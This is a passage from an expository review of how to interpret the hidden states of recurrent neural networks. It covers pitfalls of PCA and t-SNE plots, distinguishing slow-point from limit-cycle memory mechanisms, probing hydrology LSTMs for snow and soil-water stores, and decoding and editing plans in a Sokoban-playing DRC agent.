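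These figures don't undermine the line in the sentiment networks, although two or three components covered about 90% of the variance there and three components of a random walk cover 83%. Maheswaranathan and colleagues fitted their components to the states from 1,000 reviews together. Unrelated random walks head in different directions, so their combined variance would spread over many components, as it did in the untrained LSTM. Plots of single sequences can therefore be checked by fitting the axes to some sequences and measuring the share of variance those axes capture in others. In a network with 600 units, a new random walk with no preferred direction has on average 1/600 of its variance along any axis chosen in advance.

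The formula is also useful as a baseline, because only the excess over it needs explaining. For an image-recognition network with about 25 million weights, the path of the weights during training looked much like a random walk, except that the first component accounted for more of the variance than expected. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein interpret this as a consistent drift.

### Waves from smooth signals

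Smoothness alone can produce similar shapes. In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), Shinn showed that PCA returns wave-like components for signals that vary smoothly, and for brief signals that are shifted copies of one another. Dyer and Kording point out that many different datasets therefore have similar components, which makes it hard to attribute a particular meaning to any one component.

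The case of shifted signals takes one line of algebra, which *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* uses to explain a likely artefact in brain recordings. Suppose every neuron responds with the same bump-shaped signal $z(t)$, but neuron $i$ has its own strength $a_i$ and a small time shift $\tau_i$. Then

$$y_i(t) = a_i\, z(t + \tau_i) \approx a_i\, z(t) + a_i \tau_i\, z'(t)$$

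A single signal now produces two components, the bump and its slope. The slope is positive while the bump rises and negative while it falls, so plotting one against the other draws a closed loop. This looks like a rotation, although each neuron has only risen and fallen once. In the recordings, such shifts in timing can arise because the neurons come from different sessions. In an RNN, all the units share the same time steps, so a delay between two units is real. But the loop can still come from a single passing event, and it doesn't necessarily mean that the state would go around again.

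A common precaution is to repeat the analysis on shuffled data. For example, Lv and colleagues, in *Three parsimonious spatiotemporal patterns in cerebellum reveal individual traits*, shuffled the time points of brain scans 1,000 times and recomputed their components each time, using a variant of PCA that takes timing into account. Ordinary PCA ignores the order of the states, so shuffling whole states would not change the components or the share of variance each explains.

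Shuffling each unit's values separately changes the result, but it destroys the smoothness as well as the coordination between units. A random walk of 1,000 steps would easily pass this test, because its first component explains 61% of the variance and that of a shuffled copy explains well under 1%. A fairer comparison keeps the size of every step by computing the steps $h_t - h_{t-1}$, giving each a random sign and adding them up again. If the real path's first component explains no larger a share of the variance than the first components of these walks, its size is not evidence of a consistent direction.

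Comparison with an untrained network helps show whether training produced the shape. The random walk is still needed as a separate comparison, because an untrained network may lose information about earlier inputs so quickly that its path is much less smooth.

### The same sequence from two mechanisms

A plot can also show activity accurately without revealing what causes it. Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, trained about 80,000 networks on short-term memory tasks. In the main task, a plain tanh network of 100 units received a signal on one of two input channels for 30 milliseconds of simulated time. After a delay, it had to turn on the matching output for 50 milliseconds.

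The trained networks bridged the delay with sequential activity, in which different units peak at different times. Kurtkaya and colleagues show this in heat maps, with the units sorted by peak time. Sorting this way produces a diagonal band from any set of traces, even pure noise. To check whether a sequence is real, one can determine the order of the units from some runs and use it to plot their activity in others.

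Networks with similar activity sequences during the task used two different mechanisms. In one, the state moves slowly through a region of slow points, then speeds up and triggers the output. In the other, the state travels indefinitely around a closed loop, called a limit cycle. If one lap takes much longer than the task, the activity does not repeat before the task ends.

Kurtkaya and colleagues reduce each mechanism to an equation with a single learned number $r$. For slow points, the equation is

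$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x^2 + r, \qquad x(0) = 0$$

and the output turns on when $x$ crosses a distant threshold, which happens after a time of about $\pi/(2\sqrt{r})$. For the limit cycle, $x = \sin(2\pi r t)$, and the output is on while $x$ is negative. Suppose the delay is 50 time units and the response lasts 10. Setting $r$ to about 0.001 in the first system and 0.01 in the second turns both outputs on at time 50, and they agree for the rest of the task. At time 100 the cycle turns its output off, and at time 150 it turns it on again. The output of the slow-point system stays on.

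Telling the mechanisms apart therefore requires running the network beyond the end of the task. Kurtkaya and colleagues added a period nine times as long as the task and measured what share of the activity's variation was at low frequencies. They classified a network as using slow points if that share was at least half, and as using a limit cycle otherwise. This measure uses only the first two principal components, and it could mistake a very slow cycle for slow points. For a single network, the fixed-point method gives a more direct answer, because the weights determine how fast the state moves at every point on its path. But finding a fixed point near the path does not rule out a limit cycle, because in two dimensions every limit cycle surrounds at least one fixed point that the state never reaches.

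### What decides the mechanism

The mechanism also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights and is unrelated to the task. On the paper's website, Kurtkaya and colleagues show three networks trained with the same delay of 160 milliseconds. The network with a learning rate of 1 failed to learn, the one with 0.01 learned a limit cycle, and the one with 0.001 learned slow points.

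The two equations help explain this. In both, the error has a sharp minimum at the best value of $r$. If a training step makes $r$ too small, the output never turns on during the task, so small changes in $r$ have no effect on the error and learning stops. As the delay $T$ grows, the safe range of $r$ shrinks and the highest usable learning rate falls, as $T^{-4}$ to $T^{-5}$ for slow points but only as $T^{-2}$ to $T^{-3}$ for limit cycles. Doubling the delay therefore divides this limit by 16 to 32 for slow points and by 4 to 8 for cycles, so long delays and high learning rates make cycles more likely. In the trained networks, Kurtkaya and colleagues measured exponents of 4.05 for slow points and 2.72 for the boundary beyond which networks learned nothing. Both lie in the predicted ranges, which is good support for such simple equations.

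A small change to the task had an even larger effect. When the networks also had to keep their outputs at zero for 50 milliseconds after the response, slow-point solutions disappeared and only oscillating ones remained. This is probably because an oscillation turns the output off by itself, whereas a slow-point network tends to settle into a resting state with the output still on. An experimenter may end the trial at the response simply for convenience, but that choice can determine which mechanism a model of the experiment learns.

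The mechanism can change during training. One network had a line of slow points after 40,000 rounds of training. The line had begun to curve by 67,000 rounds and had become a limit cycle by 130,000.

A plot of one trained network is therefore weak evidence about how networks in general solve a task. In their main experiments, Kurtkaya and colleagues trained 100 networks from different random starts for each combination of delay and learning rate. *Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly* also reports varied solutions, with networks trained with different settings and starting weights using stable fixed points, limit cycles or both.

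### What a flattened doughnut leaves out

Some plots hide differences because they have too few dimensions. In *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*, Pellegrino and Chadwick (2025) trained a network to remember two angles. The network received them one after the other, each as a point on a circle, and had to output them in the same order after a variable delay.

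One can picture the memory by running the network on every pair of angles and plotting the states from all the runs at the same moment. The states form a loop after the first angle and a torus, the surface of a doughnut, after the second, with one point for each pair. PCA plots showed this torus and how it changed shape over time.

The torus is less informative than it looks. Pellegrino and Chadwick prove that the shape of the set of inputs restricts the shape of the set of states, whatever the network's weights. With two angles as input, the states at any one moment can fill at most a two-dimensional surface. A torus shows that the network has a different state for each pair of angles, but an untrained network that did so would also have a torus.

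A more interesting question is how the network gets each angle out at the right time. It might keep the torus rigid and turn it, so that the directions for the first angle and then those for the second line up with the readout. Or it might deform the torus by shrinking whichever angle it doesn't need at the moment. To distinguish these possibilities one has to measure distances on the torus, and a projection distorts distances. Take a state with four units:

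$$h = (\cos a,\ \sin a,\ \cos b,\ \sin b)$$

A small change in either angle moves this state by the same amount everywhere on the torus. Each unit accounts for a quarter of the variance, so a three-dimensional plot can show 75% of it. But if the plot leaves out the last unit, $b$ and $-b$ land on the same point, and the network appears to represent both angles with the same state when it doesn't.

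Pellegrino and Chadwick therefore calculated a metric, a table of how strongly the whole state responds to small changes in the angles:

$$G_{ij} = \frac{\partial h}{\partial \theta_i} \cdot \frac{\partial h}{\partial \theta_j}$$

The diagonal entry $G_{11}$ is the squared distance the state moves per unit of change in the first angle, and $G_{22}$ is the same for the second. In the example with four units, both are 1. Suppose the network then shrinks the loop for $b$ to a fifth of its size. A plot of the first two components would cover 96% of the variance but show only $a$, so the state would appear not to store $b$. The metric still detects $b$, with $G_{22} = 0.04$, and the network's next output still depends on it. The plane of context words in the sentiment networks was easy to miss for the same reason.

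No projection is involved in calculating the metric. For a network that follows $\dot h = W\phi(h) - h + Bx$, where the dot means rate of change and $\phi$ is the nonlinearity, the sensitivities come from the weights:

$$\dot A = (W\phi'(h) - I)\,A + B\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta}, \qquad A(0) = 0$$

Each column of $A$ is the derivative of the state with respect to one angle. The last term adds the direct effect of the input, and the rest of the equation carries earlier effects forward.

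The metric showed that the torus formed while the angles arrived and stayed stable over the delay. During recall, the network compressed the second angle while reporting the first, then the first while reporting the second. The directions for the reported angle also lined up better with the readout, so the network combined the two strategies. The torus was also unevenly curved. A three-dimensional plot could not have established that, because even the perfectly flat torus in the four-unit example looks curved or folded when plotted in three dimensions.

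In a second task, the network received two noisy inputs at once, and a cue indicated which one to classify as positive or negative. The state was about equally sensitive to both inputs at first, but its sensitivity to the irrelevant one had dropped sharply by the time the network answered.

As Pellegrino and Chadwick acknowledge, networks with different weights and dynamics can have the same metric, so the metric describes the shape of a memory but doesn't identify the mechanism behind it. The metric is also most useful when a few numbers can describe the input, such as two angles, and sentences need far more. To separate the effects of training from those of architecture, Pellegrino and Chadwick compared trained and untrained versions of a small non-recurrent classifier. Only the trained version stretched the space around the boundary between its classes. Untrained networks are a sensible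 comparison for recurrent memory too, because ordinary forgetting also compresses old inputs.

### Distances in t-SNE plots

PCA at least treats all distances by the same rule, since every point passes through the same linear projection. In t-SNE, the other common method for plotting states, the scale varies from point to point. The method first turns the distance $d_{ij}$ between states $i$ and $j$ into a weight,

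$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-d_{ik}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

and then arranges points in the plane so that their weights, calculated with a similar formula, match as well as possible. It chooses the width $\sigma_i$ separately for each state, so that every state has about the same effective number of neighbours. The user sets this number, known as the perplexity.

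Suppose the states form two groups, far apart and identical except that one is ten times as wide as the other. The widths $\sigma_i$ are then ten times as large in the wide group too, so the weights within the two groups are the same and t-SNE draws both at about the same size. The gap on the plot is also a poor guide to the real distance between the groups, because the weights across it are practically zero whether that distance is 50 or 500 times $\sigma_i$.

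A t-SNE plot can seriously misrepresent how fast a state moves along its path. A state that moves slowly near slow points and then speeds up takes tiny steps followed by large ones. Since t-SNE adapts to the local spacing, it can draw these steps at similar lengths and hide the slowdown that distinguishes the mechanism. It can also break a continuous path into pieces, so that the state seems to jump between two words when it moved no further than usual. Both errors can be detected by calculating the step length $\lVert h_t - h_{t-1} \rVert$ from all the units and plotting it against time beside the projection. A slowdown or jump will appear in that trace only if it is real.

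## River-flow models whose cells resemble snow and soil water

Hydrologists can compare a network's cells with variables they already use in conventional models of a river basin, the area that drains into a river. These variables track the water stored as snow, in the soil and underground. Predicting a river's flow takes memory because water can stay in these stores for months. Snow that falls in January may not reach the river until May, so a network that receives only weather data must keep some record of past weather, and that record might resemble the stores in a conventional model.

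*A trans-disciplinary review of deep learning research for water resources scientists* (2017) described the quote and line-length cells of Karpathy and colleagues to hydrologists. In *Rainfall–runoff modelling using Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) networks*, Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2018) trained LSTMs on 241 basins in the United States. The network predicted one day's flow from 365 days of precipitation, minimum and maximum temperature, solar radiation and vapour pressure, without any data on snow or soil moisture.

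Hydrologists often score such predictions by the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE):

$$\text{NSE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (\hat{Q}_t - Q_t)^2}{\sum_t (Q_t - \bar{Q})^2}$$

Here $Q_t$ is the measured flow, $\hat{Q}_t$ is the predicted flow and $\bar{Q}$ is the average measured flow. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a model that always predicts the average flow scores 0. The LSTMs trained on single basins had a mean NSE of 0.63, compared with 0.58 for an established model with a separate snow component. However, that model scored slightly higher in the typical basin.

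### A cell that rises in winter

Kratzert and colleagues also plotted one cell's value over 365 days in a snowy basin, with the temperature above it. The value started to rise around day 60, when the temperature fell below freezing, and dropped quickly after about day 200, when the daily minimum rose above freezing. Smaller wiggles in early winter matched the temperature's movements around freezing. They concluded that the network had learned to model snow. But they compared the curves by eye, without reporting a correlation, and a cell that tracked cold rather than snow could look much the same.

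The follow-up, *NeuralHydrology* (Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues, 2019), used networks with only ten cells, few enough to check them all. The researchers trained one network on a basin where 56% of the precipitation falls at temperatures below freezing, and another on a basin without snow. They correlated every cell with three stores in the established model: snow, water in the upper soil, and deeper groundwater. These stores are simulated, so a match shows that two models agree, which is weaker evidence than a match with measured snow.

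In the snowy basin, several cells correlated highly with snow. The plot shows only average correlations above 0.5, and the text gives no exact value for the best snow cell, so we know only roughly how strong the match is. In both basins, several cells followed both the upper and lower soil stores. The groundwater match was stronger in the snow-free basin, even though groundwater supplies less of that river's flow, and Kratzert and colleagues could not explain why.

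*Physics Guided Machine Learning Methods for Hydrology* (2020) describes a cleaner comparison, using an LSTM trained on the flow of a simulated river for which the true amounts of snow and soil water were known. Even the cells selected for their high correlations with these amounts did not match them very closely, which the paper attributes to too little training data.

To find out what drove the best snow cell, Kratzert and colleagues used integrated gradients. This method divides the difference between a cell's value for the real weather $x$ and its value for a baseline $x'$ among the individual inputs:

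$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

$F$ is the cell's value on the last day, and the baseline was average weather every day. In the one example plotted, precipitation raised the cell's value and solar radiation lowered it. The inputs affected the cell only when the temperature was near or below freezing. This is better evidence that the cell tracks snow than the shape of the curve is, because a cell that only recorded cold would not respond to precipitation.

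The same method, applied to the predicted flow, showed how far back the network's memory reached. In the snowy basin, it reached back less than 20 days in summer and 140 to 150 days during the spring melt, roughly to the start of winter. But it also reached back about 120 days in the wet season of the snow-free basin, so a long memory alone does not indicate snow.

### Probes in 669 basins

In *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*, Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022) trained linear probes on all 64 cells of a single LSTM, so that the probes could include quantities spread over several cells. The LSTM predicted the flow in 669 British basins from the weather and 21 fixed facts about each basin, such as its soil texture and land cover. The probes used the same weights in every basin.

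The probe targets came from ERA5-Land, a dataset that a land-surface model calculates from past weather. The median correlation across basins was 0.85 for soil moisture in the top 7 cm, 0.90 and 0.89 for the next two layers, and 0.77 for the deepest, from 1 to 2.9 metres. For snow it was 0.84 in the 33 basins where more than 5% of the precipitation falls as snow. The share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, so the probe explains about 71% of the variance in snow, not 84% as Lees and colleagues say. When they trained the snow probe on all 669 basins, the penalty on its weights pushed them all to zero, because so few basins had snow.

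The soil probes tracked changes in moisture well but often got a basin's average wetness wrong. A nonlinear probe largely corrected this error. The state may therefore encode average wetness nonlinearly, but a flexible probe could also have identified each basin from the fixed facts about it and learned its average wetness during training.

The median correlation also depended on the target, falling to 0.64 for satellite estimates of soil moisture. Those estimates had a median correlation of only 0.50 with ERA5-Land, so part of the drop may come from the data rather than the network.

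### Two curves with the same season

Snow and cold arrive together every year, so a cell can match a snow curve without any record of snowfall. Suppose that temperature follows a smooth yearly wave and that snow peaks 60 days after the coldest day. Let a cell hold a running average of past cold, in which each day's weight fades with a time constant of 60 days. This cell peaks about 47 days after the coldest day. Two yearly waves with peaks $d$ days apart have a correlation of

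$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi d}{365}\right)$$

which is 0.97 for a gap of 13 days. Real snow is absent in summer. If the snow curve is zero for half the year and follows the top half of the wave for the rest, the correlation is still 0.89. Yet this cell holds nothing about precipitation, and it would have the same value in a winter with twice as much snow.

Lees and colleagues ran two control experiments on the soil-moisture probes. In one, the probe had to predict a basin's soil moisture from another basin's state. In the other, they shifted the states by 180 days. The table gives the correlations. The scores without either change differ slightly from those in the main results.

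| Soil depth | Unaltered | State for another basin | State shifted by 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 cm | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 7–28 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 28–100 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 100–289 cm | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

The state for the wrong basin still predicts soil moisture fairly well, because British basins share their seasons and much of their weather. In the second layer, using the wrong basin's state lowers the share of variance explained from 81% to 58%, so most of the probe's success does not depend on having the right basin.

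The 180-day shift is a good test of whether the probes were reading only the time of year. Shifting a yearly wave by half a year turns it upside down, and Lees and colleagues trained new probes on the shifted data, so a probe reading a purely seasonal signal could have reversed the signs of its weights and kept its score. The large drops in score, especially in the top two layers, are good evidence that the state holds information about soil moisture beyond the time of year.

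However, they reported these controls only for soil moisture. The controls matter more for snow, because it disappears every summer and even a crude signal for "winter" would match it fairly well. Neither they nor Kratzert and colleagues reported a probe that received only the date. They also didn't remove the seasonal cycle, which can be done by subtracting each calendar day's average over many years from both the snow and cell values. The remaining values would show whether the cell is higher than usual in winters with more snow than usual.

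A probe trained on running averages of the weather would be another useful comparison. Soil moisture behaves much like a running total of rain minus losses, so even an untrained LSTM, which also mixes recent inputs, might score well. The two studies also didn't test the effect of changing the state. If a cell represents the amount of stored snow, raising its value in March should increase the predicted flow once the weather turns warm, but have little effect while the weather stays cold.

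### Cells that hold millimetres of water

The value of an ordinary LSTM cell has no physical unit. Hoedt, Kratzert and colleagues (2021), in *MC-LSTM*, designed a mass-conserving LSTM whose cells hold amounts of water. Its update is

$$m_t = R_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, x_t, \qquad c_t = (1 - o_t) \odot m_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot m_t$$

where $x_t$ is the day's precipitation. The entries of the input gate $i_t$ add up to 1, so they divide the precipitation among the cells without creating or losing any. The matrix $R_t$ moves water between cells, and each of its columns adds up to 1 for the same reason. The output gate $o_t$ then splits each cell's water into a part that leaves and a part that stays. Temperature and the other inputs affect only the gates and $R_t$.

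For example, suppose two cells hold 10 and 5 mm of water, and $R_t$ leaves them unchanged. If 4 mm of rain arrives and the input gate is (0.25, 0.75), the cells hold 11 and 8 mm, or 19 mm in total. With an output gate of (0.1, 0.5), 1.1 and 4 mm leave, and 9.9 and 4 mm remain, which still add up to 19 mm. Some rain evaporates and never reaches the river, so the network can use one cell as a "trash cell", whose water does not count towards the predicted flow.

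Hoedt and colleagues tested the mass-conserving network on 447 American basins. Its median NSE was 0.744, against 0.763 for an ordinary LSTM and 0.676 for the best conventional model. It was slightly better than the LSTM at floods, underestimating the highest 2% of flows by a median of 14.7% rather than 15.7%. Its advantage was much larger in an artificial task where conservation holds exactly. After both networks learned to add two marked numbers in a list of 100, the mass-conserving network had a mean squared error of 0.009 on lists of 1,000, compared with 0.727 for the LSTM.

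In one basin, the sum of four cells followed the snow simulated by a conventional model. The correlation is at least 0.91 according to the paper's text and at least 0.8 according to the caption. Because the cells hold water, their sum can be compared with the simulated snow in amount as well as in the shape of the curve. But someone has to choose the cells, and a network with 64 cells contains 635,376 groups of four, so a good match for one group is less surprising than it looks. The equations guarantee that the cells hold water, but they don't determine whether it is snow, soil moisture or groundwater.

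### Snow in the trash cell

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (November 2026), in *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling*, divided a snowy basin in Colorado into a grid and gave every square its own mass-conserving cells. They trained the model on river flow alone, then compared the water stored in its cells with independent estimates of soil moisture and snow. Averaged over the basin, the stored water correlated with soil moisture over time at up to 0.8, though the model's wettest areas were often in different places from those in the soil moisture estimates. The match with snow was much weaker.

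The missing snow had gone into the trash cell. The trash cell's outflow should represent losses such as evaporation, but it peaked around February, when evaporation is low and snow is building up. By June, the model had too little water and underestimated the river's flow. Its output gates were wide open by then and it was discarding almost nothing, so the water was already gone. A second version could add or remove water outside the normal accounting. It added some in May and June to replace meltwater it had failed to store, which improved its NSE at the basin's outlet from 0.76 to 0.81.

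The training set-up probably encouraged this. The strict version started each prediction empty and used only 60 days of weather, so a prediction for mid-June could not account for snow that fell before mid-April. Training also scored only the flow on the last day. If that day is in February, the predicted flow is low whether the model stores the snow or discards it, so training on the error does not favor storing it. Wang and colleagues also point to the short history and the repeated resets, but the second version used 180 days and still had no clear store of snow. They recommend adding explicit snow processes to the model.

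Their comparisons also suggest that the effect of conserving mass on performance depends on the training data. Among models that treat the basin as a single unit, the mass-conserving LSTM scored lower than the ordinary one when both were trained on this basin alone (0.68 versus 0.73), but higher when both were trained on 532 basins (0.80 versus 0.76).

Naming the cells in advance does not settle their meaning either. *Effective catchment hydrologic representations are low-dimensional but interaction-dependent* (2026) describes models with one unit intended for snow and another for soil water. Training on river flow did not guarantee that the units kept these roles, and the paper advises against reading them as literal stores. *A Gated Catchment Hydrology Model (GCHM) for Physically-Interpretable Rainfall-Evapotranspiration-Runoff Simulation* (2026) builds in more of the physics. It found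 that a model needs at least five state variables to work in all 50 basins tested, which leaves far fewer curves to interpret than the 64 cells of the British LSTM.

Changing the weather while keeping the dates the same can help show whether a model is responding to snow or to the time of year. *HydroTuring* (2026) applies such tests to a publicly released flood-forecasting LSTM. When snow fell as rain instead, the model's runoff changed by 8.4% of the precipitation, more than the 5% that the test allows. In another test, when storms were made ten times as large as the largest on record, only 7% of the added rain came out as runoff, although the soil could not have absorbed the rest. The model failed every test with weather outside its training range, so a state that resembles soil water in ordinary years may not behave like soil water in an extreme one.

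*HydroTuring* could not check the stores themselves, because the model outputs only runoff and river flow. A probe could estimate them from the state, but *Learning Land-Surface Hydrology World Model from Satellite Observations* (2026) reports mixed results with soil moisture. Probes on less constrained models estimated it about as well as a model with a built-in soil store, which could be read without a probe. But during ten-day forecasts, the state of one of these less constrained models drifted away from the states used to train the probe, and the probe's estimates had an average correlation of only 0.59 with measured soil moisture.

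## A puzzle-playing agent that holds a plan in its state

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a grid of walls and floor until every box is on a target. The player cannot pull, so a box in a corner stays there for good, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The river-flow networks needed memory because today's weather doesn't show how much snow fell in January, but a network that plays Sokoban has little use for a record of earlier positions because the current board shows everything that matters. It can still save work by carrying a plan for its next moves from one step to the next, and researchers have found such plans in the state of a network called the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC.

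### A state laid out like the board

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained the DRC by reinforcement learning, in which a network (the agent) tries moves and receives rewards. The agent gained points for getting boxes onto targets and for finishing a level, and lost a little at every step. The training was model-free, meaning the agent had no built-in simulator of the game or built-in procedure for searching through moves.

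The most studied version has three LSTM layers and runs all of them on the current board three times before each move. Each run is called a tick and updates the state.

Each layer's state is a stack of 32 grids, or channels, and every channel has one unit per square of the board. In an ordinary LSTM, every unit can feed into every other. In the DRC, the inputs to the gates come from a convolution, which combines each square with its eight neighbours:

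$$(K * h)_c(x, y) = \sum_{c'} \sum_{i=-1}^{1} \sum_{j=-1}^{1} K_{c,c'}(i, j)\; h_{c'}(x+i,\, y+j)$$

Here $h_{c'}(x, y)$ is the value of channel $c'$ at square $(x, y)$. The weights $K$, known as kernels, are the same at every square. Every square also receives a summary of the whole board, which lets some information travel faster.

This layout makes plots much easier to read. On a 10×10 board, the hidden states of the three layers have 9,600 units. In an ordinary vector, these would give a researcher 9,600 traces in arbitrary order. Here, the kernels are the same at every square, so a channel tends to mean the same thing across the board, and the researcher has only 96 channels to interpret. The researcher can draw each channel as a picture over the board, where a line of active squares from a box to a target is easy to recognise.

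The layout also helps the agent play better. After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99% of ordinary test levels, while a version with flat LSTM layers solved 74%.

### Decoding a plan square by square

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a DRC on 8×8 boards and probed its cell state for the direction from which the agent will next step onto each square and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Each label is up, down, left, right or never. The labels come from the agent's later moves, so they are only available once it has finished the level.

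The simplest probe used the 32 values at a single square in one layer, with 160 weights in all. About four squares in five had the label "never", so a probe could reach high accuracy by always giving that answer. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which for each label combines precision $P$ (the share of predictions that are right) with recall $R$ (the share of cases found):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

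For one of the two properties, the probes scored between 0.72 and 0.84, depending on the direction and layer. A baseline probe that received one square of the visible board instead of the state scored 0 on three of the four directions and 0.23 on the other. This baseline is weak, since a patch of floor doesn't show which way a box will cross it. Widening the input to 3×3 squares helped the baseline a lot but hardly helped the probes on the state. The network had evidently already brought the relevant information from elsewhere on the board to each square.

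When the decoded directions are drawn as arrows on the board, they mostly form connected routes from boxes to targets. In one level, the arrows after the first tick show a short route down through a corridor from a box to a nearby target. Following it would block the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. Over the next few ticks, a longer route replaces it. In another level, two boxes have routes to the same target for three ticks, and then one route switches to a different target. Several routes grow at once, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Bush and colleagues compare this to bidirectional search, which works from both the start and the goal until the two searches meet.

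This part of their account is based on plots of probe outputs in levels designed to make the plans easy to see. The plans' gradual growth is weak evidence of search, because a 3×3 kernel can only pass a signal to a neighbouring square, so most of what the network computes along a route has to spread bit by bit. It is harder to attribute to the architecture the way the network removes routes that would fail.

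A behavioural test supports the plots. Bush and colleagues built levels with one box and target at the mouth of a corridor and another pair at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocks the corridor. They made the agent stand still for a few steps while the network kept running. The agent solved at least half of the levels without any extra steps when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three extra steps to do so when it was 14 squares long. This would be expected if a route has to grow backward from the far end before it can affect the first push.

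### Walking in circles to gain time

Extra time also helps on levels that weren't designed for this purpose. Guez and colleagues found that it raised the DRC's success on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%, while the flat LSTM did not improve. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues retrained the DRC for *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) and measured a gain of 4.7% from six extra steps, with a slight decline beyond 16. On the levels that the agent solved only with the extra steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them.

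Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step loses it points. Most of these circles start within the first five steps of a level. At the start of a circle, the plan decoded by a probe was worse than at comparable moments (an F1 score of 51% against 68%), and it then improved faster. Making the agent stand still for six steps eliminated about 75% of the early circles. When they replaced a circle with the same number of steps standing still, the agent went on to make the same moves for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from the extra ticks of computation rather than the movement.

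*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) applies the probes of Bush and colleagues to related networks of different depths. The plan decoded from a four-layer network was at first more complete than the one from a two-layer network, but the two-layer network caught up over the next few moves and solved nearly the same share of levels. This fits the idea that the state carries an unfinished plan from one move to the next.

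### Making the agent follow another plan

To test whether the decoded plan affects the agent's moves, Bush and colleagues used levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. They edited the cell state at chosen squares by

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

where $w_k$ is the probe's weight vector for label $k$. They added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

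| Edited layer | Agent takes the long walk | Same, random vectors | Agent pushes a box the long way | Same, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

Random vectors of similar length often worked too, presumably because many large disturbances can make the short route unusable, but the trained vectors did much better. After the edit, the probe also decoded a plan that followed the long route. The edit had added a direction to only the first square of that route, so the network must have filled in the rest.

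Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test in 2024, with about 24,000 cases from the hardest set of standard levels. Editing a box's planned direction changed its actual direction as intended in 49% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without obviously trapping the box. For the agent's own direction, the figures were 7% and 21%. These rates are probably lower than the 90–99% in the walking levels because the levels were different. Later work by the same group found that the agent's planned path affects its moves only when it isn't pushing a box, and walking levels consist largely of such moves. In most cases the network also replaced an imposed plan with a better one once the edits stopped, so it constantly revises its plan.

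### Channels that mark future moves

A probe combines many channels, which can hide a simpler arrangement. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of a DRC by eye and found that many can be read directly. For example, one channel is strongly active at the squares from which the agent will later push a box to the right. They call these path channels and count 59 of them: 20 for box movements, 10 for the agent's movements and 29 that combine several directions. The activations are often shifted by a square or two relative to the board, and this shift has to be corrected before plotting.

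Short-term path channels mark moves up to about ten steps ahead, and long-term path channels mark moves ten to fifty steps ahead. The long-term channels are useful when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. The second box's move stays in a long-term channel until the first box has passed, then appears in a short-term one.

To check that the network uses these channels as memory, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what a channel had carried over from earlier steps and let the network recompute its value from a recent view of the board. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 channels reduced the share by 10.5%. The number of channels does not explain the difference, because doing it to a random 37 of the path channels reduced the share by 41.3%.

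Editing the box channels changed the agent's next action as intended in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than the best result with the earlier probe. Editing the agent's channels did so in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% with a probe. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the difference to channels that correlate with the plan but don't affect the moves. A probe also uses those channels, so edits based on it are less precise.

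This network carries its plan mainly in the hidden state, unlike the LSTMs of earlier sections, which stored long-term information in the cell state. Replacing the old cell state with its average at the start of every step lowered the solve rate by about 21%, while doing the same to the hidden state left the agent unable to solve any level. The recurrent kernels rewrite the plan at every tick, and the forget gates contribute little.

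### How routes grow and compete

Because each path channel has a clear meaning, we can read the kernels between them as rules for changing a plan. Suppose a channel marks pushes to the right, and its kernel has a weight of 0.8 on the left-hand neighbour and zero elsewhere. A value of 1 at a box produces 0.8 one square to the right at the next tick, 0.64 two squares to the right at the tick after that, and so on. A kernel with its weight on the right-hand neighbour extends a route backwards from a target in the same way.

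In this toy version, only 0.11 is left after ten squares. Similarly, on boards much larger than those in training, the values in the real network's path channels fade after 10 to 15 squares and the route never connects. Multiplying the toy weight by 1.2 gives 0.96, which leaves 0.66 after ten squares. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the real network's recurrent kernels by 1.2, it solved zigzag levels of up to 25×25 squares instead of 15×15. (They had replaced the original readout, which only fits 10×10 boards.) A factor of 1.4 would raise the toy weight to 1.12, so values would grow with distance. In the real network, that factor produced chaotic activity on a 40×40 board.

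The table lists the steps they identified and the evidence for each beyond the channel pictures.

| Step | What the weights do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Start a route | The visible board activates path channels near boxes, targets and the agent. | Weights |
| Extend it | Kernels pass activity to the next square. Weaker ones let the route turn. | Weights, and the test with larger boards |
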